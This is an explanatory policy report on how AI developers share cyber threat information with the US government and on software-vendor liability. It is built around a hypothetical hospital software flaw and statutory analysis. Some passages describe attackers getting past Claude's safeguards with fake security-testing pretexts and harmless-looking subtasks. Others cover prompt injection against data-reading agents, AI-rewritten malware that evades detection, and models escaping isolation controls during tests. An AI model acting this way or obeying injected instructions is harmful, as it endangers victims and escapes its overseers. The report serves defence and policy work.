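# Sharing cyber threat information between AI developers and government, and holding software vendors liable for insecure products

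## Why are AI developers involved in both threat sharing and software liability?

Cyber threat sharing is the exchange of threat information, meaning facts that help others recognise or stop an attack on computer systems, such as the addresses, methods and accounts an attacker uses, or weaknesses in a program. Software liability is the law on who pays when insecure software lets an attacker in. AI developers, the companies that train and offer the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), are involved in both because attackers use their models, the models find weaknesses in other companies' programs, and programmers use the models to write new programs.

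Official bodies in the United States now ask for progress in both areas. In June 2026 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for better software quality and more effective sharing of threat intelligence, as Galvin (2026) reported in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by GAO, Congress's auditor, several experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. But the two aims can conflict, and the easiest way to see why is to follow a single software weakness from the day someone writes it.

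### The life of one flaw

Norfield, a hypothetical software vendor, sells hospitals a program for receiving scans from outside clinics. One of its programmers, working with an AI coding assistant, adds a new upload page. The code joins the sender's file name to the name of the folder for incoming scans and saves the file at that location. Nobody adds a check on the file name. Most operating systems read two dots and a slash as "go up one folder", so a sender who puts them in a file name can save a file somewhere else, such as among the programs that the hospital's server runs.

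The missing check is a vulnerability, meaning a software flaw that an attacker could use. Nobody knows about it in March. Norfield ships the program, the hospitals install it, and it works for every sender whose file has an ordinary name.

Early in June, a security team at an AI developer uses a model to examine Norfield's program, and the model finds the missing check. To confirm that the flaw is real, the team has the model write an exploit, a working way to break in through the flaw, and tries it on a test machine. For a few days, only the AI developer knows about the flaw. On 8 June, the developer writes to Norfield privately and allows time for a fix before publishing anything, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

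Norfield's staff reproduce the fault, rank it against the other reports they have received and start on a patch, a code change that removes the flaw (here, by refusing any file name that leads out of the folder). They deliberately hold off telling the hospitals, which are the software's operators, because, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* explains, announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists. CERT/CC is a long-established centre for coordinating such disclosures, and its table of roles shows operators receiving an advisory only when the public does. A government agency may know earlier, but only if somebody brings it in as a coordinator. An executive order of June 2026 could make that more common. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure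 Security Agency (CISA) to set up, with AI companies, a clearinghouse for finding flaws and distributing patches.

Secrecy also carries a risk because, as CERT/CC points out, if one person can find a flaw, so can somebody else. In July a criminal group finds the missing check, has an AI model write an exploit, and copies patient records from Alder Hospital on the 12th. By then Norfield has known about the flaw for 34 days, but Alder doesn't know it exists and at first sees only some odd traffic. If the group used the AI developer's own model, the developer's logs contain the exploit being written, whether or not anyone there has noticed. CISA learns of the break-in when Alder or somebody else reports it.

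On 10 August Norfield publishes the patch and an advisory. The flaw is now public, and attackers who had never heard of it can compare the old code with the new to see which line changed. The patch only protects operators who have installed it, and Birch Hospital wants to test it first and then find a quiet night to restart its servers. On 22 August, before Birch has installed the patch, attackers break into the hospital's systems as well.

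A real case from autumn 2026 was similar in some ways. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Another firm, Wiz, found the flaw independently. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while OpenAI, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the flaw was made public. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has since developed a five-stage response plan based on the episode, in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

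### Witness, finder, supplier and vendor

An AI developer can turn up at almost any point in that story, and its position changes each time.

It is a witness because most people reach the leading models over the internet, so an attacker's requests pass through the developer's own systems. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into performing 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign, with people only supervising. Anthropic's own monitoring caught it, a point that CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, uses to argue for closer sharing between AI companies and government. The case was no oddity. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents from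 first reconnaissance to the theft of data. (Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body that six large AI companies support, so this is the industry's own account.)

A developer has an incomplete view of how attackers use AI. GAO describes a February 2026 attack in which one low-skilled person used several commercial AI services, and each provider presumably saw only part of it. An attacker who runs an openly released model on private machines sends no requests to any developer. Some of those models come from adversarial distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs at scale and against the owner's terms. The copy gains abilities from the original but, as Meserole notes, not its safeguards.

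AI developers also find flaws in other people's software. In 2025 Google reported that it had used its Big Sleep agent to find about 20 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs, and a team at Berkeley found 15 with models that are now long out of date. Developers have since given selected defenders access to stronger models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Often a customer finds the flaw, as Calif did. A customer who does so outside any such programme may never tell the developer, even though the whole exchange is in the developer's logs.

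As a supplier, the developer provides tools that write code. Meserole stresses that these tools can help by flagging insecure habits while a programmer is still typing and by rewriting old programs in safer languages. But Norfield's assistant proposed the upload line without the check, and it may have proposed much the same line to other companies that week. If so, the developer is best placed to spot the pattern.

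Finally, an AI developer is a vendor like Norfield. It sells chat applications, coding tools and agents that act on a user's behalf, and these products have flaws too. One known danger is an agent that can read private data, takes in content from strangers and can send messages out. A stranger can plant instructions in a document the agent reads and have it send the private data elsewhere. When an outside researcher reports such a flaw, the AI developer has to confirm it, prioritize it and fix it.

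These positions conflict. Suppose that in July the developer's monitoring staff see someone writing an exploit for the flaw that their colleagues reported to Norfield in June. A quick warning to the hospitals might save Alder's records, but it would also document that the developer's model helped with the attack and how long its staff took to notice.

### How the law can respond to a flaw

Civil liability means that a court can order one party to compensate another for harm. The claimant must have suffered a loss and have a legal ground for the claim.

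The most familiar ground is negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm to someone the careless party had a duty to protect. Everything turns on conduct. Would a reasonable vendor have checked the file name in March? Would it have released a patch within 34 days of the letter? Norfield's knowledge counts heavily here, because ignoring a known danger is harder to excuse than missing an unknown one. Birch's case is weaker than Alder's, since Birch had a patch available for twelve days and a court may hold its delay against it. (American courts often reject negligence claims over software for a separate reason, namely that the loss is purely financial.)

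Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The court asks whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. In its simplest form, this rule makes the June letter almost irrelevant, because a program that lets strangers install their own software on a hospital's server is defective whether or not Norfield knew about the flaw. Rules of this kind usually limit who may claim and for what sort of damage, so a vendor is not liable for all the harm a defect causes.

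Under regulation, by contrast, a legislature or agency sets duties in advance, such as handling reports of flaws promptly. An authority can fine a company that fails to meet them, even if no attack occurs. The fine normally goes to the state, not to Alder.

Immunity blocks a legal claim that might otherwise succeed. A safe harbour is immunity that applies only to parties that meet stated conditions. Legislators like safe harbours because they can use the conditions to reward behaviour they want, such as telling the government about an attack. The protection a safe harbour gives depends on which claim it blocks.

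### Protection for sharing is not protection for the flaw

Lawmakers protect companies that share threat information because they otherwise have good reasons to keep quiet. According to CNAS, an American company that reported a vulnerability in its systems before 2015 risked exposing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny or being sued by its own shareholders. In May 2000, a financial-sector sharing group learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus reached an estimated tenth of the world's connected devices. Without information from private companies, the government may not know the extent of the threats it faces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

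The same worry has returned with AI. Experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

Liability rules, by contrast, apply after a loss. When patient records are lost, the law has to settle whether the hospital or whoever could have prevented the loss should bear it. To decide, a court wants to know who knew what, and when. The sentence "Norfield's upload page does not check file names, and Norfield has not fixed it" is therefore valuable both as a warning and as evidence. American law makes this overlap explicit. Congress protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", and *Definitions* in the U.S. Code (2024) includes in that term any information necessary to describe or identify a security vulnerability.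 The AI developer's letter of 8 June fits that description.

Suppose Norfield forwards the letter to CISA and to two competitors whose programs may contain the same line, and someone sues Norfield for doing so. *Protection from liability* in the U.S. Code (2024), a section of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), requires a court to promptly dismiss a claim against a private company "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator if the company followed the Act's rules. A stopgap measure extends the Act only until 11 December 2026. If Alder sues Norfield over the missing check, the section gives Norfield no defence, because that claim is about the flaw, not the sharing. The section also contains no rule that would keep the letter out of evidence.

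Under the same section, nothing in the Act creates a duty to warn others or to act after receiving an indicator. Norfield's lawyers would point to this, but it only means Alder cannot base its claim on the Act. The provision does not expressly cancel a duty of care Norfield may have under other law.

Congress drew this line even more sharply in a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA. The law protects a company only from litigation "solely based on the submission" of a report, according to *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* in the U.S. Code. If Birch reports its break-in and its patients then sue, they cannot use the report in court, or any draft that Birch's staff wrote only to prepare it. They can still demand the email in which the IT department put off the patch, because staff did not write it solely to prepare the report. Regulators generally may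 not act against Birch on facts that they obtained solely through its report, but they may act on the same facts if they get them from another source.

A vendor could fairly object that immunity for sharing a flaw removes only the smaller risk if the expensive lawsuit is about the flaw itself. Under a negligence rule, the vendor may still prefer not to look too hard for flaws or write too much down. But it seems worse to let sharing a flaw also remove liability for it. Norfield could then send CISA a message on 9 June, leave the code as it was, and owe Alder nothing in July. Strict liability is another way to weaken the motive for wilful ignorance, since ignorance is no defence, but it makes careful vendors pay too.

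An AI developer that reports an attacker's methods to CISA can be legally protected for sharing them, but that protection doesn't cover a claim that the developer carelessly let its model help the attacker. Similarly, when a coding assistant leaves out a security check, the record of the session exists before anyone shares it, so the rules on sharing don't determine who is liable for the resulting code. A 2025 report, *Tipping the Scales*, listed clearer federal rules on reasonable care and liability for cyber harms from frontier AI among its priorities for policymakers.

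## What do AI developers learn about attacks, and who receives it?

An AI developer's logs can record the attacker's side of a break-in, which the victim rarely sees. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating the cyber rules in its usage policy. Two thirds of those accounts had used AI to write malware or do similar offensive work, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the findings, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

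### What the logs are worth to a defender

Two long cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) illustrate what a developer can observe. In one, a group that Anthropic links to the Russian state spied on Ukrainian and European governments and on makers of military drones. The other involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money to keep it private.

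The attacker's list of targets is probably the most valuable information in the logs, because the developer may be the only outsider who has it before the attack. A security firm can spot a malicious address on a customer's network, but it can't see the attacker's plans. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the Russian group's planning, scanning and live attacks. A developer can warn such targets without going through an agency or industry body. If an attacker names Alder Hospital in a July session, for example, the developer can telephone the hospital. Attackers haven't named Birch yet, so Birch needs information that helps hospitals in general, such as the attackers' addresses, their methods or the flaw itself.

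Operators can block addresses and file fingerprints automatically and search old records for them, but both go out of date quickly. The Russian group kept its tools on disposable servers, and when a security product recognised its malware, its AI agents rewrote the code until the product no longer detected it. A fingerprint of the old file doesn't match the new one, so a warning could be useless within a day. GAO lists a similar incident from June 2026, based on industry reporting, in which AI agents tested malicious code against different security products.

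Information about an attacker's methods stays useful longer than the addresses of its servers. The Russian group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, and offered the guests malware. A hotel chain that knows this can check its Wi-Fi settings for unexplained changes, even if the next attacker uses different servers.

Prompts show what an attacker was trying to do and which pretexts got past a model's safeguards. This is mainly useful to other AI developers, since the same attackers may be trying the same pretexts on their models. But sharing prompts may expose victims' private information. The Russian group, for example, used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, some of which may appear in the session records.

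The account used in an attack may not belong to the attacker. One ShinyHunters affiliate stole an API key, the password that lets a customer's programs access a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An agency that received only the name on the account would have looked for the customer whose key was stolen.

A developer still has only part of the information, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges. The hotel attacks suggest how much two companies can add to each other's knowledge. Microsoft had described the same Wi-Fi method in July 2026, and in September Anthropic added how the attackers used AI to run the operation and whom they targeted.

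### The espionage case of 2025

The best-known example of a developer catching an attacker in its logs is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested an exploit, and summarised the results. A person then read the summary and approved the break-in. In Anthropic's example, Claude's work took one to four hours and the person's took two to ten minutes.

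Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other internal systems and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. People decided which data to take. Anthropic derived its figure of 80 to 90 percent for the model's share of this step-by-step work from the number, speed and pattern of requests. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

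Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Their framework also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless alone. At its peak, the framework sent several requests a second, and the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, which hindered the attackers.

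Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it. Anthropic did not name the authorities, say how many organisations it had warned or say when it warned any of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a victim was warned within hours or on the tenth day, by which time an attacker who had started with a few passwords could have taken a database.

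Critics also complained about the report's lack of indicators of compromise, traces such as addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Security firms often publish pages of these. Without them, outsiders could not search their own records for signs of the attackers, or test Anthropic's claims about who the attackers were and how much the model had done.

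The criticism is fair as applied to the public report. File fingerprints might have helped less than usual, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, but addresses and domains would have been useful. Anthropic may have shared those privately, since it says it informed authorities and industry partners.

The September 2026 report partly answers the complaint. Anthropic names the Russian group's malware, connects the group to one that other researchers already track, and includes a heading for indicators of compromise. The report also prints snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. But some of the activity dated from December 2025, nine months before the report. Defenders can learn what to expect from reports like this, but an organisation under attack needs a faster way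 to get information.

### CISA's checklist

CISA gives AI developers in the United States the most detailed instructions on sharing threat information. Through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the agency and private companies exchange this information and plan responses. In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), CISA asks AI companies to share "early and often" and provides a checklist with nine headings. Sharing is voluntary, and CISA accepts incomplete reports.

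Comparing Anthropic's public account of the espionage case with the checklist gives a sense of what a thorough report would add, though the account was never meant as a submission to CISA.

| What CISA asks for | What Anthropic's public report contains |
|---|---|
| Type of event, source of the information and confidence in it | A confirmed attack, seen in Anthropic's own systems |
| How the attack came to light, with addresses, domains, file fingerprints and times | Sustained activity in mid-September; no addresses, domains or fingerprints |
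| Flaws involved | One general type of flaw, with no product named |
| AI systems involved, including model version and connected software | Claude Code and the standard that linked it to other tools; no model version |
| Victims, their location and what they lost | About 30 targets in several sectors and countries; no names |
| Wider effects, such as spread within networks and harm to business | Spread and data theft; nothing on harm to business |
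| Steps taken to limit the damage | Banned accounts and better detection |
| Who the attacker is, how sure the sender is, and techniques used | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with techniques but little supporting evidence |
| Technical material, including the prompts and the model's responses | A description of the pretext; no full prompts |

The gaps are mostly in details that another organisation could use directly in its own defences. Some headings also fit the case badly. CISA wrote the playbook largely for attacks *on* AI systems, and included questions about training data, model architecture and the type of "adversarial AI attack". These details matter less than those of the hospital's systems when a criminal uses a working model to rob a hospital.

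After receiving a report, CISA checks it, removes identifying details and adds what it knows from elsewhere. It may then warn victims, expose the attackers' servers or pass the information to companies, states and foreign partners. Senders control how far it travels by means of the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels. CISA asks for unpublished exploits through a separate form, and it excludes wider AI safety risks, such as danger to life or health. (The 2015 Act protects a report only where its contents count as cyber threat indicators or defensive measures.)

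It is uncertain how well CISA can do this now. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) quoted unnamed sources who said the agency lacked resources and leadership and was playing a secondary role in the response to AI models that can hack. In October, the White House announced a separate task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

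The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed standards for reporting by AI developers. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes possible approaches but no adopted rule.

### Other places to send a warning

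Operators often hear about threats through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where members of an industry, such as water or finance, exchange threat information. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first built around a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The plan gave the job jointly to the Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

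Seven months later, the proposal was still a draft. CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters on 3 February 2026 that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what industry already had, and to design the center well enough that companies would not later set up a parallel group. The center does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

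*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed in August 2026. Under the draft, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, warn affected organisations promptly and study failures together. No single vendor could control the findings. The exchange might also publish tests and detection rules for anyone to use.

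SAFE is mainly for reporting AI agents that do something they shouldn't, a problem that ordinary vulnerability reporting handles poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during the company's own cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that there is no patch to issue in such a case. Krell expects the most useful reports to be about agents that tried to cross a boundary and failed, because nobody publishes those today. SAFE's backers are still inviting the public to help write its rules, so it can't receive much yet. It also might not help with a criminal who uses a model exactly as a paying customer would.

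The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has working arrangements with the leading developers. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test unreleased models, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The government learns from these tests what a model could help an attacker do, but they won't reveal what somebody is doing with a released model this week, which is Alder's problem.

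Sector ISACs are closer to the people who need the warning. A health ISAC could tell Birch about an attack on Alder the same day, if the developer sent it usable information. But this network is changing. Eight large American telecom companies set up their own centre in May 2026 (McCann, 2026, *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*). The industry's older centre sits inside CISA. According to TeleInfoToday (2026), the companies wanted more direct exchange with one another, a need that became clear during their response to the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign.

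Developers can also share what they learn about attacks with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" to government and ways to alert one another, Axios reported.

Most of these channels carry information away from the developer. OpenAI also wants to receive more information, including details of the servers, tools and targets that agencies associate with known attackers. It already compares suspicious activity with outside intelligence to identify attackers and stolen accounts, so better intelligence would help it identify more of them.

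*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) goes further and proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where officials and developers could examine secret intelligence together. Its main evidence is the government's 12 June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the reason, and the two sides took until 30 June to restore access. Hersman thinks they were improvising without an agreed set of facts. But the proposal is aimed more at biological weapons than at hacking, because Hersman thinks cyber defenders have better-developed arrangements, at least for information that isn't secret.

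### Does sharing work?

Automated Indicator Sharing is CISA's service for sending threat indicators directly between organisations' computers. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the service's total number of federal and non-federal users had fallen by 65 percent from a peak in 2020. The office had already told CISA to find a way to recruit and keep participants, and CISA was still working on it. CISA said it had no immediate plan to end the service, even if the 2015 Act expired.

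A fall in users is a bad sign, but it doesn't measure how much information flows or whether it helps. A few large participants could supply most of the useful indicators. Some organisations may have left because they found a better commercial source, and they might be no worse protected.

Evidence on how quickly shared threat information arrives, and how useful it is, comes mostly from people's accounts. In GAO's November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity, experts judged that companies share too little data, but GAO did not quantify the harm. Earlier GAO work found that operators in most critical sectors had trouble with CISA, including slow replies and inconsistent sharing, according to Defense Daily's *Critical Infrastructure Stakeholders Cite Challenges In Working With CISA, GAO Reports*. Complaints like these from many industries are hard to dismiss, but they don't measure how old a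 typical indicator is when it arrives or how often one stops an attack.

GAO reported that CISA upgraded a sharing platform to deal with poor data quality and delays, and signed agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to make the platform easier for agencies to use. To know whether these steps worked, someone would have to compare the delays before and after the upgrade and see how recipients used the information.

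Recipients may not have the staff to act on what they receive. Many local governments have fewer than five people working on security, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). They are also taking on more of their own defence after changes in federal support for the ISAC that serves them. The pilot, which began in September 2026, will test whether OpenAI's technology can help such organisations find flaws and decide which to fix first. That help may matter more to a small security team than a longer list of malicious addresses.

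The prediction that sharing would fall by 80 to 90 percent without the 2015 Act needs more caution than any other figure in the renewal debate, because it is an estimate of how companies and their lawyers would react. The Act has since lapsed twice, which gave officials a chance to check, but no count of sharing before, during and after the lapses appears to be public. Short lapses would be an imperfect test, since a company that expects Congress to restore the law may keep sharing.

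The drop in Automated Indicator Sharing suggests that legal protection isn't enough to keep organisations in a sharing programme they don't find useful. But the drop happened while the Act was still in force, so it doesn't test the prediction either. Organisations might share even less without protection, and the inspector general's figures can't show whether they would.

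## What legal risks does sharing carry, and which does US law remove?

Suppose that in July someone at the AI developer spots the criminal group writing its exploit for Norfield's program. The developer wants to send the attacker's address, the prompts and a note on the missing check to CISA, the health industry's ISAC and a rival developer. Its lawyers will first ask who could sue or penalise it for sharing this information.

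### How a warning can hurt the sender

Sharing users' prompts carries the most obvious legal risk. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986, generally forbids companies that offer communication services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages. It also limits which customer records they may give the government without a legal order. A provider may disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, and it may warn the government of an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. An attack on intensive-care equipment might count as an emergency, but the theft of Alder's patient records probably wouldn't, and those records are not the developer's property. Whether the law covers conversations with a chatbot is open to argument, since Congress had e-mail and remote storage in mind. But users can sue for violations, so a careful developer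 will assume that it does.

Sharing may also breach customer contracts. Business customers often negotiate confidentiality clauses, and a developer's own terms may restrict what it does with prompts. If an attacker uses a stolen API key, the session is recorded under an innocent customer's account, and that customer may object when the developer shares the log.

Once a federal agency has the log, journalists, competitors and claimants' lawyers can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act. That law already exempts confidential business information, but the agency and the courts, not the company, decide whether the exemption applies.

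Legal privilege is even easier to lose. Companies often have their lawyers commission the technical analysis of an attack so that opponents can't obtain it in a lawsuit. Showing a privileged document to an outsider usually waives the privilege, so a developer that sends such an analysis to CISA could also make it available to everyone who later sues.

Regulators may read the report too. A log of failed safeguards could help a consumer protection agency argue that the developer's public claims about safety were misleading. Shareholders might complain that the directors damaged the company by revealing a weakness. They might also allege fraud if the company sent CISA a frank report and gave investors an optimistic statement in the same month.

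### What the 2015 Act allows

Congress dealt with many of these risks in the 2015 Act. Its main permission, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, allows a company to share a cyber threat indicator with another company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the Stored Communications Act and any other statute that would forbid the disclosure. The permission also covers defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting the attacker's malware, but not anything that damages someone else's system.

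A cybersecurity purpose means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or a flaw. The system doesn't have to belong to the sender, so the developer can share information to protect Alder. A similar permission lets a company monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and a separate provision blocks lawsuits over that monitoring. Both help a developer that searches its logs for attackers.

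Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, however, nothing in the Act supersedes a contract or terms of service, or cancels anyone's trade secret rights. This is in tension with the liability shield, which bars any "cause of action" over protected sharing, because a claim for breach of contract is a cause of action. If a customer sued, the developer would argue that the shield blocks the claim, and the customer would reply that making a contract unenforceable effectively supersedes it. The customer seems to have the better argument where the contract expressly forbids disclosure, since otherwise the provision on contracts would have very little effect. A developer can avoid the dispute by reserving the right in its terms to share threat information.

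Before sharing an indicator, the sender must also review it, or run software on it, to remove any information that the sender knows is personal and that is not directly related to a threat. The sender can leave in the attacker's e-mail address but must remove the names of Alder's patients if they appear in the session. The name of the customer whose API key the attacker stole is a less clear case, because it may help an investigator trace the theft but would not help a hospital block the attacker.

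Recipients must also protect the information they receive from unauthorised access and obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on it, which gives some legal force to labels such as the Traffic Light Protocol.

The government may use indicators only for purposes that Congress listed. According to the U.S. Code, these include cybersecurity, identifying security flaws and the source of a threat, and responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. Officials may also use indicators to protect children from serious threats and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

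Federal and state authorities may not use an indicator that a company gave the federal government to regulate the company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. Because this protection covers only lawful activities, a regulator could still argue that the company was breaking the law. The U.S. Code also allows authorities with specific powers over cybersecurity to use indicators when they write new rules, so a developer's reports about misuse of its models could contribute to regulations that later bind it.

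The liability shield protects only sharing that follows the Act's rules. A developer that sends the whole session, including patients' names, could lose the shield just when someone has a good privacy claim against it.

| Risk | Main protection in the 2015 Act | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Communications-privacy law | Permission to share notwithstanding other law, plus the liability shield | Anything that is not an indicator or defensive measure; irrelevant personal information that the sender knew about |
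| Customer contracts | No express protection; the shield may help | Breach of a promise of confidentiality |
| Public-records requests | Exemption from federal, state and local disclosure laws | Disclosure that the law requires in a criminal prosecution |
| Loss of legal privilege | Giving an indicator to the federal government waives no privilege | Giving it to an ISAC, a rival or another company |
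| Use by regulators | Ban on using shared indicators against lawful activity | The same facts from another source; new cybersecurity rules |
| Shareholder suits | Shield against claims over the sharing itself | Claims over the flaw, the attack or misleading statements to investors |

The gap over privilege is easy to miss, because the Act generally encourages companies to share with each other as much as with the government. A developer can safely send an ISAC the attacker's address and methods, which are facts that privilege doesn't cover in the first place. It should think twice before attaching its lawyers' analysis. (The Act also has an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange indicators.)

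### The right address in government

When companies share with one another, their protection from liability doesn't depend on how they send the information. To be protected when sharing with the federal government, a company must share in a manner consistent with a process that the Department of Homeland Security runs, according to the U.S. Code's liability section. The government uses that process to receive threat indicators by e-mail, web form or an automated connection.

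Congress made two exceptions. A company that has already shared an indicator may discuss it with any federal agency to describe the threat or develop a defence. A regulated company may also communicate with its own federal regulator about a threat.

Developers do not have to use the Homeland Security process. A developer that e-mails another department instead still has permission to share. It also appears to keep the protections for privilege and against public-records requests, because Congress attached those to giving indicators to the federal government, not specifically to Homeland Security. But the developer risks losing prompt dismissal of a lawsuit, and although it might still win, it would first have to pay lawyers to argue the case.

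This matters for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House ordered in June. The government launched it on 14 July, with the Treasury in the lead alongside CISA and the Department of War (formerly Defense). According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Gold Eagle collects and sorts flaws that AI models have found, then passes selected ones to VINCE, a disclosure platform that CERT/CC runs at Carnegie Mellon University. The firm warns companies not to assume that reporting through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government or satisfies the rule on channels. As of late July, the administration had not published confidentiality rules for submissions.

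A company has a decent argument that the law protects reports it sends to Gold Eagle. CISA is part of Homeland Security, helps to manage Gold Eagle, and already uses VINCE to receive reports for its own disclosure programme. If the department treats Gold Eagle as part of its statutory process, a report sent there has gone through the right channel. The argument is much weaker if the Treasury runs the intake as its own.

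If the university instead counts as a private recipient, the condition about federal channels doesn't apply to a company that reports a flaw to VINCE. The company would then keep the shield, but it would be unclear whether privilege applied, at least until the report reached an agency.

The President could remove most of the uncertainty by designating another "appropriate Federal entity" to run an additional process with the same protections. The President must first explain to Congress why this is necessary and wait 30 days. The U.S. Code's list of these entities includes the Treasury, Commerce and Defense Departments, but Congress barred the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, from being designated. No designation of the Treasury or Commerce appears to be public.

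Unless an exception applies, the liability shield doesn't seem to cover a report sent directly to Commerce. A developer might still write to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about an attack, because the center already tests unreleased models. But the center is not the developer's regulator, and its testing agreements don't make it part of the Homeland Security process. The practical answer is to send the indicator to Homeland Security first and then discuss it with Commerce, which the exception for previously shared indicators seems to allow. A bank can write directly to its federal supervisor under the exception for regulators.

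K&L Gates points to another source of protection, the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which has its own safeguards against public-records requests and regulatory use for submissions that the government validates. Another law firm, Wiley Rein, suggests in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the terms for taking part in Gold Eagle could provide some contractual protection. Such a contract can bind the agencies that sign it to confidentiality, but it can't make a court dismiss a lawsuit by a customer who didn't sign it.

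ANCHOR-CI, the Department of Homeland Security's new council for working with critical infrastructure companies, has a similar weakness because it provides no liability protection of its own. Members must rely on the 2015 Act, which is poorly suited to meetings. A hospital executive who describes an attacker's method is sharing an indicator, but it is unclear whether describing it aloud satisfies a rule about e-mails, web forms and automated connections. An executive who admits that the hospital takes three weeks to install patches may not be sharing an indicator, even though officials planning for an attack would want to know about the delay.

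### What counts as an indicator?

The U.S. Code defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as hostile scanning of a network, security flaws, methods of exploiting a flaw or defeating a security control, tricks that lead legitimate users to let an attacker in, and the harm from an incident. The definition also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits its disclosure.

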